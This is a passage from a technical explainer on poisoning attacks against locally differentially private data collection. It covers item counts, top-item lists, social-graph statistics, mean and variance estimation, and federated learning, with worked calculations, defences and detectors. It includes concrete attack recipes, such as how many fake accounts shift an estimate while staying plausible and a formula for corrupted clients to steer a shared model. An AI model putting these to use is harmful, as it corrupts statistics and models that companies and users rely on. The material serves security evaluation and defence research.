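An attacker can also switch the noise off by deleting one line of the client's code, which requires no theory of optimal attacks. When there is only one target, an account that encodes it correctly and sends it without randomising achieves the maximal gain. Under OUE the resulting row contains a single 1, which makes it conspicuous, but under kRR and OLH the message looks ordinary.

### A worked case, and an impossible answer

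In Cao and colleagues' default setting, 5% of users are fake, the attacker targets one item with a true share of 1%, and ε = 1. Their synthetic dataset has 1,024 items and a million honest users, so the attacker needs about 52,600 fake accounts to reach 5%.

| What the fake accounts send | Gain | Estimated share afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Honest reports of the target | 0.05 | 6% |
| Best reports under OUE or OLH | 0.16 | 17% |
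| Best reports under kRR | 29.8 | 2,983% |

The last estimate is impossible, since it would mean thirty times as many holders as people. From it, the server's operator can tell that some reports did not come from honest devices (or that the software has a fault), and which item to suspect. The other estimates are further evidence of this. Under kRR each report names one item, so the estimated shares always add up to exactly 1, and the shares of the remaining 1,023 items must total about −29.

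This does not let the server repair the estimate. About 53,600 reports name the target, and only about 990 of them are honest. About 975 of the honest reports would name the target by chance even if nobody held the item, so the true 1% share adds only about 17. Even without the attack, the server could not have measured that share, because the honest estimate has a standard deviation of nearly 2 percentage points. An engineer would not choose kRR for 1,024 items at this budget, so the figure of 30 is more an illustration of the mechanism than a description of a likely incident.

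A careful attacker would also avoid such a result. Under kRR, lifting the target from 1% to 6% takes only about 84 fake accounts among a million honest users, and the estimate would be believable, at only about 2.7 standard deviations above the honest one. The same lift takes about 16,000 accounts under OUE, and about 53,000 by lying alone. Checking for impossible values catches an attacker who uses too many accounts, but not one who calculates how many are needed.

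### Gains against the noise

The study uses two real datasets and one synthetic one. In the first real dataset, the items are the units that responded to alarm calls to the San Francisco Fire Department. In the second, they are the cities in American records of 2017 from the IPUMS census collection. The synthetic data follow a Zipf distribution, in which a few items are very common and most are rare. The table shows the results for each dataset under the default setting, with the gain also expressed in standard deviations of the honest estimate. Cao and colleagues give the ratios for the synthetic data, and the other rows follow from their formulas.

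| Dataset | Items | Honest users | Gain under OUE or OLH | Gain under kRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic (Zipf) | 1,024 | 1,000,000 | 0.16 (82 standard deviations) | 29.8 (1,600) |
| Fire alarms | 244 | 548,868 | 0.16 (61) | 7.1 (580) |
| Census cities | 102 | 389,894 | 0.16 (51) | 3.0 (316) |

The gain under OUE and OLH does not depend on the number of items or users. More users only reduce the noise, so the gain from the same share of fake accounts is larger relative to it. Most of these results were calculated without experiments, because the formulas for kRR and OUE give exact averages. Cao and colleagues tested OLH with real hash functions, and the measured gain from honest reports of a target was close to the theoretical one.

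Under kRR, ten targets share one gain, while under OUE each target gets its own. In the census data with ten targets and 5% fake users, the total gains were therefore much closer than with one target, at 2.72 under kRR and 1.58 under OUE.

### More privacy, less security

All the formulas for the maximal gain attack contain the term 1/(e^ε − 1), which grows as ε shrinks. Cao and colleagues state as a theorem that, for kRR, OUE and OLH, a smaller privacy budget always gives the attacker a larger gain. The best false report is equally effective at any ε before the server scales it, but the server amplifies every report more when the budget is smaller. The gain from input tampering does not change with ε, as in the yes-or-no survey.

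The table keeps the other default values on the synthetic data and varies only ε.

| ε | Honest reports of the target | Best reports, OUE or OLH | The same in standard deviations | Best reports, kRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 1.05 | 53 | 486 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 64 | 79 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 82 | 30 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 135 | 8.1 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 368 | 1.0 |

At ε = 0.1, 5% of the users can push an item's estimated share above 100%. Raising ε reduces the gain, but under OUE it never falls below about 2β. Even at a very large ε, an honest holder's bit survives the noise only half of the time. The server scales up its counts to correct for this, so a bit that an attacker always sets to 1 counts at least double. Under kRR the gain falls towards β, but with 1,024 items it gets close only at values of ε far larger than those in the table.

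The theorem concerns the absolute gain. Relative to the honest noise, the attack under OUE becomes stronger as privacy weakens, because the noise shrinks faster than the gain. The gain is roughly β√n × e^(ε/2) standard deviations of that noise, whereas the corresponding figure for the yes-or-no question in the previous section did not depend on ε. The absolute gain matters to a company that promotes every item above a fixed share, such as 10%. If the company only wants to know whether an item has become more popular since last month, a loose privacy budget offers no protection, since even a small number of fake accounts would produce a change that looks statistically certain.

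The choice of protocol depends on robustness as well as accuracy. OUE and OLH limit the attacker more than kRR does whenever

d > (2r − 1)(e^ε − 1) + 3r.

With one target at ε = 1, kRR is the easier protocol to manipulate when there are five or more items. It is also the more accurate protocol for up to ten items, so accuracy and security conflict for a survey with eight possible answers. At ε = 4, they conflict over a much wider range, from 57 to 165 items.

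The maximal gain attack has become a standard test for new designs. *Fully Oblivious Differential Privacy for Frequency Estimation in the Augmented Shuffle Model* (2026) uses it to evaluate a system in which users don't add the noise themselves, and notes that protocols that only shuffle locally randomised reports are most vulnerable when ε is small. The theorem applies to counting, and researchers who attack averages have found a case where vulnerability falls as ε shrinks.

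### Getting onto the list of top items

Many companies want only a list of the most popular items, such as the twenty most common new words. Estimating every item's share is slow when there are millions of them, so protocols for finding these "heavy hitters" narrow the search in stages. Cao and colleagues attack the Prefix Extending Method (PEM), which encodes each item as a string of bits and divides users into ten groups by default.

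The first group reports only the opening bits, or prefix, of its items, using OLH. The server estimates which prefixes are most common and keeps the top k. The next group reports slightly longer prefixes, and the server considers only those that extend the ones it kept. The last group reports complete strings, and the server returns the top k. With 1,024 items and k = 20, for example, the first group reports 6 of the 10 bits, so the server compares 64 prefixes.

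To attack PEM, each fake account applies the maximal gain attack to the target items' prefixes, at the length its group reports. Random assignment puts about the same share of fake accounts in every group, so the targets get a similar boost in each round. The targets must survive every round, but they don't need to reach any particular estimated share.

In the experiments, the attacker chose ten random items from outside the true top twenty. With about 5% fake users, all ten entered the list on all three datasets. The same 5% was enough to put ten items into a top 15, or fifteen items into a top 20, so the attacker chose most of the published list. Changing the number of groups or the privacy budget made almost no difference, probably because the attack pushed the items up by far more than was necessary.

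In the heavy-hitter experiments, fake users who tampered with the randomiser to send crafted reports got every target onto the list. Fake users who sent random reports, or who claimed to hold a target but ran the randomiser honestly, got no targets onto the list, even when they made up 10% of all users. Claiming a target spreads the fake users over ten targets, so at 10% each target gains only about one percentage point. A crafted report supports most of the targets at once, and in the census experiment with 5% fake users, such reports gave each target nearly twelve points.

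A published list of popular words also leaves out some of the evidence of tampering, because it shows the words and their order but not their estimated shares, which might look absurd. The server sees those shares during the rounds, but rescaling them to plausible values would not change the ranking.

### When the report is a list of friends

Some companies want statistics about a network, such as who has the most contacts. Each user's raw value is a list of contacts, which the device writes as a row of bits, one for every other user. The device applies randomised response to each bit, and the server combines the rows into a noisy map of the network.

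A false contact list contains claims about particular other people, which the server uses to estimate facts about them as well as about the sender, whereas a false item can change only totals over the whole population. Imola, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Robustness of Locally Differentially Private Graph Analysis Against Poisoning*, studied how such lists affect estimates of a user's degree, the number of contacts they have. If the server relies on the user's own row, a corrupted user with no contacts can send a row of ones and appear connected to all n − 1 others. In a network of 4,000 people, one message therefore creates 3,999 false contacts, while one false OUE report in a survey of 4,000 people at ε = 1 adds about three holders to an item. A user who lies about the list but still runs the randomiser reaches the full n − 1 only about half of the time when ε is small.

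Corrupted users can also change the estimated degree of an honest person who has sent a correct row. If m corrupted users report on their links with that person, they can shift the estimate by about m contacts by lying about their input, or by m × e^ε/(e^ε − 1) by tampering with the randomiser. With 40 corrupted users and ε = 0.3, these shifts are about 40 and 154 contacts. The shift can go in either direction, so a group could hide a popular person as well as promote one of its own members.

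Imola and colleagues tested such attacks on a Facebook network of about 4,000 people and a dense artificial network of 4,000. Corrupting 1% of the users was enough to cause serious damage. Tampering with the report caused up to 9.1 times as much error as lying about the list, with 1,500 corrupted users at ε = 0.3. One attack caused 112 times as much error at ε = 0.1 as at ε = 3. Both figures come from a protocol that already collects each link from both of its ends and checks for contradictions. With raw lists and the same check, 40 colluding users could give one member of the group at most 79 false contacts. With noisy reports, honest users contradict each other too, so the server has to tolerate many mismatches.

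Noise also helps the attacker hide, and this does not depend on debiasing. *Data Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy Protocols for Graphs* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2024) adapts the maximal gain attack to networks. Each fake user claims as many links to the target people as possible while keeping its total number of links within the average for a noisy row. In a Facebook network of 4,039 people, the true average is 44 contacts. If the whole privacy budget protects the rows, randomised response raises this average to about 115 at ε = 4 and about 1,100 at ε = 1.

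Suppose 5% of the users are fake and another 5% are targets, about 202 of each. By the formula of He and colleagues, each target then gains about 108 apparent contacts at ε = 4. At ε = 1 the fake users can link to every target without exceeding the average, and the gain rises to about 147. In their experiments on four networks, the gain in degree also fell as ε increased. The attack on clustering, which measures how often a person's contacts know each other, was less sensitive to ε. In that attack, the fake users link to one another first and then to the targets, because two connected contacts of the same target form a triangle with it.

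A false link has its widest effect when the server counts triangles in the whole network. In a network of n people, each link belongs to n − 2 possible triangles, one for every other person, so changing a single bit can affect all of them. *Data Poisoning Attacks to Locally Differentially Private Triangle Counting Protocols* uses this in a step-by-step attack. The attacker calculates how much each link that a corrupted user could add would raise the final estimate, adds the link that raises it most, and repeats until the corrupted users reach their limit. If no link would complete a triangle, the attacker links two well-connected people so that later links can complete triangles.

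One of the attacked protocols replaces each reported bit with a debiased value and multiplies the three values for each possible triangle. At ε = 2, a reported 1 counts as 1.16 and a 0 as −0.16, so adding a link raises its value by 1.31. One false link between two people with 50 common contacts therefore adds about 66 triangles on average (1.31 × 50). An attacker who can see the noisy reports can add more by choosing pairs whose number of common contacts the noise has already inflated.

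The default attack corrupts 5% of users and lets each change 20 entries. In a collaboration network of 18,772 astrophysicists with 198,110 links, this adds about 18,800 false links, each of which touches 18,770 possible triangles. The worst-case bound multiplies these two numbers by the largest change in any one triangle. It is loose because few links can have the maximum effect at once. In the experiments, the attack still distorted the counts much more reliably than random changes did, and it also worked when the attacker knew only the corrupted users' own noisy reports. Lowering the count is harder than raising it because the attacker can delete only links that appear in the noisy reports and that corrupted users are responsible for reporting.

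An attacker can choose when to add fake users to a network that changes over time. In *Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy Protocols for Dynamic Graphs*, Liu, Bao and colleagues (2026) divide a fixed number of fake users among successive snapshots of a network. They tested three real networks and an artificial one, with 986 to 27,927 users and 12 or 20 snapshots each. Placing more fake users in the later snapshots generally did more damage than spreading them evenly or at random, across measures of degree, clustering, triangles and average distance to other users.

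Part of that advantage comes from the damage score that Liu and colleagues use, which gives later snapshots more weight. If the damage in each of 12 snapshots were proportional to the number of fake users in it, and each snapshot counted 0.8 times as much as the next, matching the schedule to the weights would raise the score by about half, even if the attack were no better in any other respect. The effect of privacy was also less regular than in item counting. The damage mostly fell as ε rose from 1 to 4, but on a network of mailing-list replies it later rose again. The number of active users there shrank faster than the number of links, which raised the average degree and so let each fake user claim more links.

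## Estimating an average: steering the result to a chosen value

An attacker promoting a homepage usually wants its count to be as high as possible. A company tampering with a rival's market survey may instead want a specific false result, such as an average income slightly below the true one, because the rival would discard an absurd figure. *Fine-grained Poisoning Attack to Local Differential Privacy Protocols* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack designed for this purpose. The attacker picks a mean and a variance (a measure of how widely the values are spread) and sends reports that bring the server's estimates close to both.

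### How the server learns a mean and a variance

Each device first rescales its value, such as an income, to a number x between −1 and +1. The attack works against two randomisers for such numbers. Stochastic Rounding (SR) sends only −1 or +1, and it sends +1 with probability

½ + (x/2) × (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1).

A device that holds 0 sends either answer with equal probability, and one that holds +1 or −1 runs ordinary randomised response. The server multiplies the average report by the same debiasing factor c as in the yes-or-no survey (2.16 at ε = 1).

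The Piecewise Mechanism (PM) sends a number between −s and s, where s = (e^(ε/2) + 1)/(e^(ε/2) − 1), or 4.08 at ε = 1. At ε = 1, the device draws the number from a window whose position depends on x 62% of the time, and otherwise from the rest of the range. The report equals x on average, so the server doesn't need to rescale it. The amplification comes from the wide range, because a forged report can be as large as 4.08. PM is more accurate than SR at large ε, but at ε = 1 one forged report counts for almost twice as much as it does under SR.

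To estimate the variance, the server randomly splits the users into two halves. Devices in one half report their value and devices in the other report its square, so each person needs to answer only once. The server then subtracts the square of the average from the average square.

### Solving for the false reports

The attacker needs to estimate the number of honest users, the sum of their values and the sum of the squares of those values. The attacker can use the results of regular surveys, which companies and governments often publish and which change little from one round to the next. The attacker can also take over a few real users' devices, read their values and extrapolate.

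Let n be the number of users in all, S the sum of the honest values and Q the sum of their squares. To reach a mean μ and a variance σ², the forged reports must contribute, after debiasing,

(nμ − S)/2 in the half that reports values, and

(n(σ² + μ²) − Q)/2 in the half that reports squares.

Suppose the values of 90,000 honest users have a mean of 0.10 and a variance of 0.30, so the average of their squares is 0.31. An attacker adds 10,000 fake accounts and wants to raise the estimated mean to 0.20 without changing the estimated variance. The server uses SR with ε = 1.

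- Among those reporting values, the total must be 50,000 × 0.20 = 10,000. The 45,000 honest users supply about 4,500, so 5,000 fake accounts must supply 5,500. Each +1 counts as 2.16, so the attacker needs 2,542 more +1s than −1s. That means 3,771 accounts send +1 and 1,229 send −1.
- Among those reporting squares, the total must be 50,000 × 0.34 = 17,000. The honest users supply about 13,950, which leaves 3,050. Here 3,205 fake accounts send +1 and 1,795 send −1.

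Each of these reports is an ordinary SR message. Under PM, the attacker could divide the required total equally among the fake accounts, but thousands of identical decimals would stand out. Li and colleagues therefore have the attacker vary the reports at random while keeping their sum fixed.

The same 10,000 accounts could not reach this target by lying about their data, because the 5,000 in the first half would have to claim an average value of 1.1, and the scale ends at 1. Each false value also determines its square, so accounts that claim extreme values raise the variance along with the mean. Solving the two equations shows that lying would take 18,000 accounts, each claiming 0.7, whereas about 4,600 are enough with forged reports.

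### How close the result lands

Li and colleagues tested the attack on New York taxi mileages (83,130 records), American incomes (2.39 million) and the pay of San Francisco employees (97,220). By default, about a tenth of the users were fake and ε was 1. They simulated the attacker's background knowledge by taking 1,000 random users from each dataset, and ran each attack 100 times.

Forged reports came closer to the target than lies did on all three datasets. On the taxi data, the mean squared error around the target mean was about 30% lower, and for variances under SR the reduction reached 50%. In the best case, forged reports missed the target mean by 0.22%, compared with 0.58% for lies. The largest improvement for a target variance reduced the miss from 17% to 3.7%. The comparison has no results for lies at some targets, because a tenth of the users was too few to reach them.

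These percentages probably describe averages over the 100 runs, which would make the attack look more accurate than it is in a single survey. On the San Francisco data at ε = 1, the reported miss for the mean is 0.03%, but the researchers' error formula implies that a single survey would typically miss by about 0.0085, or 1% of the target. A real attacker gets one attempt per survey, so the 1% figure is more relevant, though a result that close to the target would still mislead.

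The attacker misses the target partly because of noise from honest devices, which the attacker can't control, and partly because of imperfect knowledge of the honest values. The second part of the miss doesn't depend on ε. In one taxi experiment, the attacker's estimate of the sum of honest values was off by 18%, and the attack produced a mean of 0.056 instead of 0.06 and a variance of 0.329 instead of 0.33. The 18% error was tiny on the full scale because the true mean was almost 0. In the worked example above, an attacker who learned the honest mean from 1,000 hijacked devices would typically miss by 0.016 because of imperfect knowledge alone. The honest noise at ε = 1 causes a miss of only about 0.009.

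### A larger push or a closer landing

Li and colleagues prove that the error around the target mean shrinks as ε grows. They call this "security-privacy consistency", because stronger privacy makes their attack less precise. This appears to contradict a theorem by Cao and colleagues, which shows that a smaller ε gives an attacker targeting item counts a larger gain. For the variance, Li and colleagues' proof covers only an upper bound on the error. That bound includes a constant of 1, although the true variance cannot exceed 1 on the scale used, so it is too loose to support the claim and the evidence comes from the experiments.

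Both findings are correct because they measure different things. The table applies SR to the worked example and assumes the attacker knows the honest data exactly.

| ε | Highest mean that 10,000 fake accounts can reach | Fake accounts needed for a mean of 0.20 | Typical miss around a reachable target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.09 (off the scale) | 450 | 0.085 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 2,300 | 0.017 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 4,600 | 0.009 |
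| 2 | 0.22 | 8,100 | 0.005 |
| 4 | 0.19 | 10,700 | 0.004 |

The second and third columns show how far the attack moves the estimate, which is what Cao and colleagues measured. This shift grows as ε shrinks because each forged report counts for more. The last column shows how precisely the estimate hits the chosen value, which improves as ε grows because honest devices add less noise.

Li and colleagues find it disturbing that some attack does well at either end of the range of ε, since this complicates the choice of ε. The problem seems smaller than that, because the noise that makes the attacker miss the target is the survey's own error. At ε = 0.1, an estimate from the 90,000 honest users alone would typically miss the true mean by 0.094, slightly more than the attacker misses the target. A company that lowered ε to make the attack less precise would make its own results less precise by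 just as much, and 450 accounts could then have the same effect as 10,700 at the higher ε. It makes more sense to choose ε for privacy and accuracy, and then to prefer the larger end of the acceptable range for security. This limits how far an attacker can move the mean but doesn't prevent small shifts. At any ε, the 10,000 accounts could raise the mean to about 0.19 simply by lying, if the attacker didn't care about the variance.

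The pattern is less consistent for other kinds of data. *Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy Protocols for Key-Value Data* (2021) examines pairs such as a film and its rating. Under one protocol, PrivKVM, the effect of ε depends on how many items the attacker promotes. As ε shrinks, the gain in frequency grows for one target item, stays the same for two, and shrinks for more than two.

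*Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy Protocols for Trajectory Data* (2025) tests four protocols that collect people's routes across a city. Two of them use OUE or OLH to count short stretches of road, and forged reports do more damage to these two at small ε. In the other two, the device sends a complete noisy route and the server keeps it as it is, so a forged route full of the attacker's chosen places has the same effect at any ε. False routes that go through the randomiser work better at large ε, since more of each route survives the noise.

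### Recovering the true average

Li and colleagues also propose a way to repair a poisoned estimate. The server draws many random subsets of users and computes the mean of each. It then sorts these means into two groups with k-means, a clustering algorithm, and takes the centre of the larger group as its estimate. It does the same for the squared values. There are too many possible subsets to use them all, but 5,000 were enough in the experiments.

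The researchers reason that most users are honest, so most subsets should have a mean near the truth. This is hard to reconcile with random sampling. If a tenth of the users are fake, a subset of 1,000 contains about 100 fake users, give or take ten, so they shift the mean of nearly every subset by a similar amount. For at least half of the subsets to contain no fake users, each could have at most six members, and the mean of such a small subset would be mostly noise.

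The results on the taxi data are mixed, which fits this doubt. The method reduced the error at a well-chosen subset size but made the estimate worse when the subsets were too small or too large. The researchers found the best size by comparing estimates with the true answer, which a real server would not have. The method worked best when fake users were few and the target was far from the truth, so it would least hinder a patient attacker who shifts the mean slightly.

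*Differential Aggregation against General Colluding Attackers* (Du, Ye and colleagues, 2023) estimates how much false reports contribute to the total and subtracts that amount, without trying to identify the malicious users. The server treats the reports as a mixture of honest values that passed through the known randomiser and false values that bypassed it, and uses an iterative algorithm to find the mixture that best fits them. This works best at small ε, because honest reports are then spread almost evenly and a cluster of false ones stands out. The server therefore assigns users at random to groups with different privacy budgets, and those with smaller budgets report several times.

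In a test on about a million taxi records, the k-means method left a mean squared error between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁵, while the refined versions of Du and colleagues' method reached about 10⁻¹⁰. The ranking is more credible than the exact errors, because with that many users and a privacy budget of 2, the noise from honest users alone gives an error of nearly 10⁻⁶, far above 10⁻¹⁰.

The mixture method also has weaknesses. It looks for false reports on only one side of the mean, so its error rose sharply when attackers placed roughly 20–30% of their reports on the other side as decoys, although decoys also weaken the attack. It missed users who lied only about their input, since their reports pass through the randomiser like everyone else's. Adding the mixture method to k-means reduced the error from such lies by nearly 30% compared with k-means alone.

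### Shifting a whole distribution

A mean and a variance leave out much that a company may want to know, such as how many customers are very poor. In *On the Robustness of LDP Protocols for Numerical Attributes* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024), which appeared at the NDSS security conference in 2025, three of the same researchers studied protocols that estimate the full distribution. Their attacker tries to shift the whole distribution towards the highest values, as someone might do with an app's ratings.

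Most of the protocols divide the range into 32 bins and count them like items, with kRR, OUE, OLH or the one-bit protocol of Cheu and colleagues. A distribution can't contain negative shares, so the server sets negative estimates to zero and adds the same amount to each remaining one until they total 100%. In Square Wave (SW), the device sends a number instead of a bin. At ε = 1, a device with a value between 0 and 1 sends a number between about −0.26 and 1.26, and numbers within 0.26 of the true value are e times as likely as the others. The server then searches for the distribution that best fits the reports, averaging neighbouring values during the search.

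To compare such different protocols, Li and colleagues introduce two measures. The absolute shift gain is the sum of the gaps between the true and estimated cumulative curves, which measures how far the average has moved to the right. The shift gain ratio divides this by the shift that the same number of users would cause by claiming the highest value and randomising it honestly. A ratio of 1 means forging reports is no more effective than lying about the value. The maximum is 1/β, which the attacker reaches when the server places everyone in the top bin.

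The table gives results for 2.19 million taxi pick-up times with 5% of the users corrupted. The shifts are fractions of the range. Lying would produce a shift of about 0.02, and the ratios are based on that figure. The last column concerns the detector described below.

| Protocol | Shift at ε = 0.2 | Shift at ε = 1 | Ratio to lying at ε = 1 | Detector's score at ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-bit, server picks the signs | 0.18 | 0.05 | 2.5 | 0.50 |
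| Square Wave | 0.23 | 0.06 | 3.3 | 1.00 |
| OLH, server picks the hash function | 0.20 | 0.08 | 3.9 | 0.48 |
| OLH, user picks the hash function | 0.34 | 0.23 | 12 | 1.00 |
| One-bit, user picks the signs | 0.39 | 0.39 | 20 | 1.00 |
| kRR | 0.39 | 0.39 | 20 | 1.00 |
| OUE | 0.39 | 0.39 | 20 | 1.00 |

The researchers write that the attack is no more effective than lying once ε reaches about 1. That doesn't hold on this dataset, where every protocol still has a ratio above 2.

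A shift of 0.39 means that the server's estimate puts almost everyone in the top bin. The clean-up step lets 5% of the users cause this. Suppose honest users are spread evenly over the 32 bins, about 3% in each, and the server uses OUE at ε = 1. Each forged row has a 1 for the top bin and 0s elsewhere. The top bin's estimate rises to about 19%. The others fall to about −3%, because the server subtracts the support each row would give them by chance, and the forged rows give them none. The server sets all 31 negative estimates to zero and adds the missing 81% to the top bin, the only one left. If it had added an equal amount to all 32 estimates before removing negative ones, the top bin would have had about 24%.

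This is also why it helps if the server picks the hash function. An attacker who picks it can search for one that groups the top bin only with other high bins, and the researchers' attacker chose from 1,000 candidates. If the server assigns the function, each forged report still supports the top bin, but it also supports a random selection of the other bins at about the expected rate, so the estimates for those bins stay above zero. Having the server assign the signs has the same effect in the one-bit protocol.

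Square Wave resists for a different reason, which is that it never produces negative estimates and its averaging flattens sudden peaks. Putting every forged report in the rightmost bin was usually weaker than lying, and sometimes moved the distribution the wrong way. Spreading the reports over the whole region above 1 worked much better. At ε = 0.1, such attacks on synthetic data had a ratio above 10, so Square Wave is only comparatively safe.

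The number of bins g into which a hash function sorts the values also matters. Li and colleagues prove that, before the clean-up, the expected shift grows with g, and their experiments show the same pattern after it. The reason is visible in the weight of one forged report for the top bin, which works out as

(e^ε + g − 1)/(e^ε − 1).

At ε = 1, the weight of a forged report is 2.2 for g = 2, 2.7 for g = 3 and 19.6 for g = 32. With a larger g, each report also supports fewer other bins, which weakens the protection from assigned functions. Designers normally choose g for accuracy alone, which gives 3 in this study's version of OLH at ε = 1. Reducing g to 2 would increase the noise from honest reports by about 11% and cut the weight of a forged report by about a fifth, which seems worthwhile wherever fake accounts are cheap.

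### Detecting the shift without examples of attacks

Li and colleagues call their detector "zero-shot" because it needs no known attacks or true data to learn from. The server estimates a distribution from the reports it received, draws an artificial population from that distribution, and runs the honest randomiser on it. If the original reports were honest, the artificial ones should resemble them. Forged reports often form a pattern that any honest population would be unlikely to produce, and then the artificial reports look different.

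To measure how much difference is normal, the server repeats the procedure starting from the artificial reports, which are certainly honest. It simulates each stage ten times and measures the distance between the sets of reports. It then uses a standard statistical test, Kolmogorov–Smirnov, to check whether the distances from the real reports look like those between the artificial ones.

The researchers score the detector by its AUC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen attacked collection as more suspicious than a clean one. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. With 5% corrupted users, the detector scored at least 0.97 against every attack on Square Wave in all three datasets. On the taxi data, it scored 1.00 for kRR, OUE and the protocols where users pick the hash function or the signs. An earlier check by Cao and colleagues, which counts the reports that support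 a suspected target, never scored above 0.575 on the taxi data.

The detector did little better than guessing when the server assigned the hash function or the signs. At ε = 0.2, corrupting 5% of users moved the taxi distribution by about a fifth of its range, yet the detector scored only 0.56 to 0.65. An attacker restricted to one bit or one bin number leaves little evidence, so the protocols that best limit the damage also tend to make it harder to detect. Square Wave avoids this trade-off and is more accurate for numerical data, which is why Li and colleagues prefer it.

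The result shows whether someone tampered with the collection as a whole, but not which accounts to remove. The repeated simulations may also be too slow for real-time use with many users, and the distance measure suits only values with a natural order. An attacker can also imitate the noise. When 1% of users sent forged reports to Square Wave from a wider region that resembled the honest output for the highest value, the score on the taxi data at ε = 1 fell to 0.56. However, this attack shifted the average by only 0.012 of the range, about three times as much as lying would have.

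## Training a shared model: federated learning with local noise

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay on many devices. A server sends the current model to a group of devices, called clients. Each client trains the model a little further on its own data and sends back the changed version. The server averages these versions into the next model. A training run repeats this for tens or hundreds of rounds. Google has used the method to predict words on its keyboard.

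A model is a long list of numbers, called weights, so the server is again estimating an average, now of millions of numbers. The raw data never leave the client, but the changed weights can reveal information about them. Naseri, Hayes and De Cristofaro (2020), in *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning*, showed this with four clients and a collection of small photographs. A server that interfered with the training could tell with 91% accuracy whether a client's data included a given photograph, compared with 50% for guessing. When the clients added noise (ε = 8.6), the server's accuracy fell to 53%, and the model's own accuracy fell from 82% to 68%.

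### Noisy gradients or rounded weights

The client can add the noise during training, as in LDPSGD, the protocol that Naseri and colleagues tested. It picks a random batch of its examples, computes a gradient for each one, and clips the gradients, shrinking any that are longer than a limit C to length C. It then adds up the clipped gradients, adds Gaussian noise to every entry of the sum, divides by the batch size, and uses the result to update the weights. Clipping limits how far one example can change the sum, and the noise is large enough to hide a change of that size. After several such steps, the client sends its weights to the server.

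*PrivateFL* (Yang, Hui and colleagues, 2023) works in the same way, except that each client also trains a small layer of its own, which transforms the client's data before they reach the shared model. This layer stays on the device and recovers some of the accuracy lost to the noise.

The other way is to train without noise and randomise the finished weights. *LDP-FL* (Sun, Qian and Chen, 2020) does this by rounding. For each layer of the model, the server announces a centre c and a radius r, and the client clips its weights to the range from c − r to c + r. The client then applies the Stochastic Rounding of the previous section to each weight separately, which turns it into either c + kr or c − kr. Here k is the debiasing factor from the yes-or-no survey, (e^ε + 1)/(e^ε − 1), which the client now builds into its report. With c = 0, r = 0.075 and ε = 1, the two possible values are ±0.162,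 and a weight of 0.03 becomes +0.162 about 59% of the time.

The two kinds of protocol give very different guarantees for the same ε. Under LDPSGD and PrivateFL, the budget covers all of a client's uploads over the whole training run, but it hides only one example among the client's data. A person who contributes hundreds of similar photographs gets much less protection. Naseri and colleagues tried to infer the race of the people in a client's photographs from the client's updates, and noise at ε = 10.7 barely hindered them.

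Under LDP-FL, the budget covers a single weight in a single round. Budgets add up, so the guarantee for everything a client sends over T rounds with d weights is only Tdε. The image-recognition network ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, so at ε = 2.5 for 100 rounds the total would be about 2.8 billion, which is too large to give any meaningful privacy. Sun and colleagues avoid adding up the budgets by having clients send each weight as a separate anonymous message after a random delay. They argue that a budget of ε for each weight is enough if the server can't tell which weights came from the same client. Clients would also have to hide their network addresses, for example with a proxy or Tor.

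### Two attacks on the model

Wang, Tong and colleagues (2025) attacked all three protocols in *On Evaluating the Poisoning Robustness of Federated Learning under Local Differential Privacy*. Their attacker wants the shared model to fail for everyone.

Ordinary training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's predictions are. In the loss-reversal attack, a corrupted client adjusts them to increase the loss. The client needs only its own data and the current model to do this.

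In the target-model attack, the corrupted clients also know how many clients there are, and they use this to cancel the honest contribution. Each one first trains honestly for a round, which gives an estimate θ_est of what honest clients will send. It then trains with the loss reversed to get a bad model, θ_target, that it wants the server to end up with. With n clients of whom m are corrupted, each corrupted client sends

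θ_adv = [n × θ_target − (n − m) × θ_est] / m.

With 20 clients, 2 of them corrupted, θ_adv is 10 × θ_target − 9 × θ_est, which is ten times as far from θ_est as θ_target is. The server adds 18 honest updates, each close to θ_est, to two copies of θ_adv, which total 20 × θ_target − 18 × θ_est. The honest part cancels, and the average is θ_target. If the estimate of the honest average is wrong by some amount, the result misses the target by 90% of that amount.

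Both attacks have an input-tampering version and a version that bypasses the randomiser. For loss reversal the difference is simple. In the input version, the reversed gradients go through clipping and noise, or the reversed weights go through random rounding, as the protocol prescribes. What bypassing means depends on the protocol:

- Under LDPSGD and PrivateFL, the corrupted client skips both the clipping and the noise. It can then send numbers of any size, because the server accepts any list of real numbers as an update.
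- Under LDP-FL, the client must still send one of the two permitted numbers for each weight, or the server would notice. It skips only the chance element and sends the upper number whenever w is above c, and the lower one otherwise. In the example above, the weight of 0.03 always becomes +0.162, more than five times its real value.

The input version of the target-model attack is harder to classify. For LDPSGD and PrivateFL, the published algorithm adds the noise while it trains θ_target and applies the cancelling formula afterwards. The client then sends a tenfold exaggeration that the honest program would never produce, so this is not input tampering in the sense of lying about the data. For LDP-FL, the crafted weights go through the rounding step, but the attack appears not to clip them to the permitted range first, and a weight far enough outside that range always rounds the same way.

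### Two corrupted clients out of twenty

Wang and colleagues used 20 clients, all of which took part in every round, and corrupted two of them. The models classified images of handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and colour photographs (CIFAR-10), with ten classes in each dataset. All clients held a similar mixture of classes. The networks were a small one called VGG-Mini and, for the photographs only, ResNet-18. For LDPSGD and PrivateFL, ε was 13 on the digits and clothing and 85 on the photographs. For LDP-FL, ε per weight was 0.75 on the digits, 1 on the clothing and 2.5 on the photographs.

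The table gives the percentage of test images that the final model got wrong. A model that guesses at random is wrong about 90% of the time. The random updates column is a baseline in which corrupted clients send meaningless numbers.

| Protocol, data and network | No attack | Random updates | Reversed loss, input | Reversed loss, bypass | Target model, input | Target model, bypass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
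| LDPSGD, digits, VGG-Mini | 5.24 | 30.94 | 84.70 | 88.65 | 88.65 | 88.65 |
| LDPSGD, clothing, VGG-Mini | 22.37 | 40.00 | 55.88 | 55.37 | 90.00 | 90.00 |
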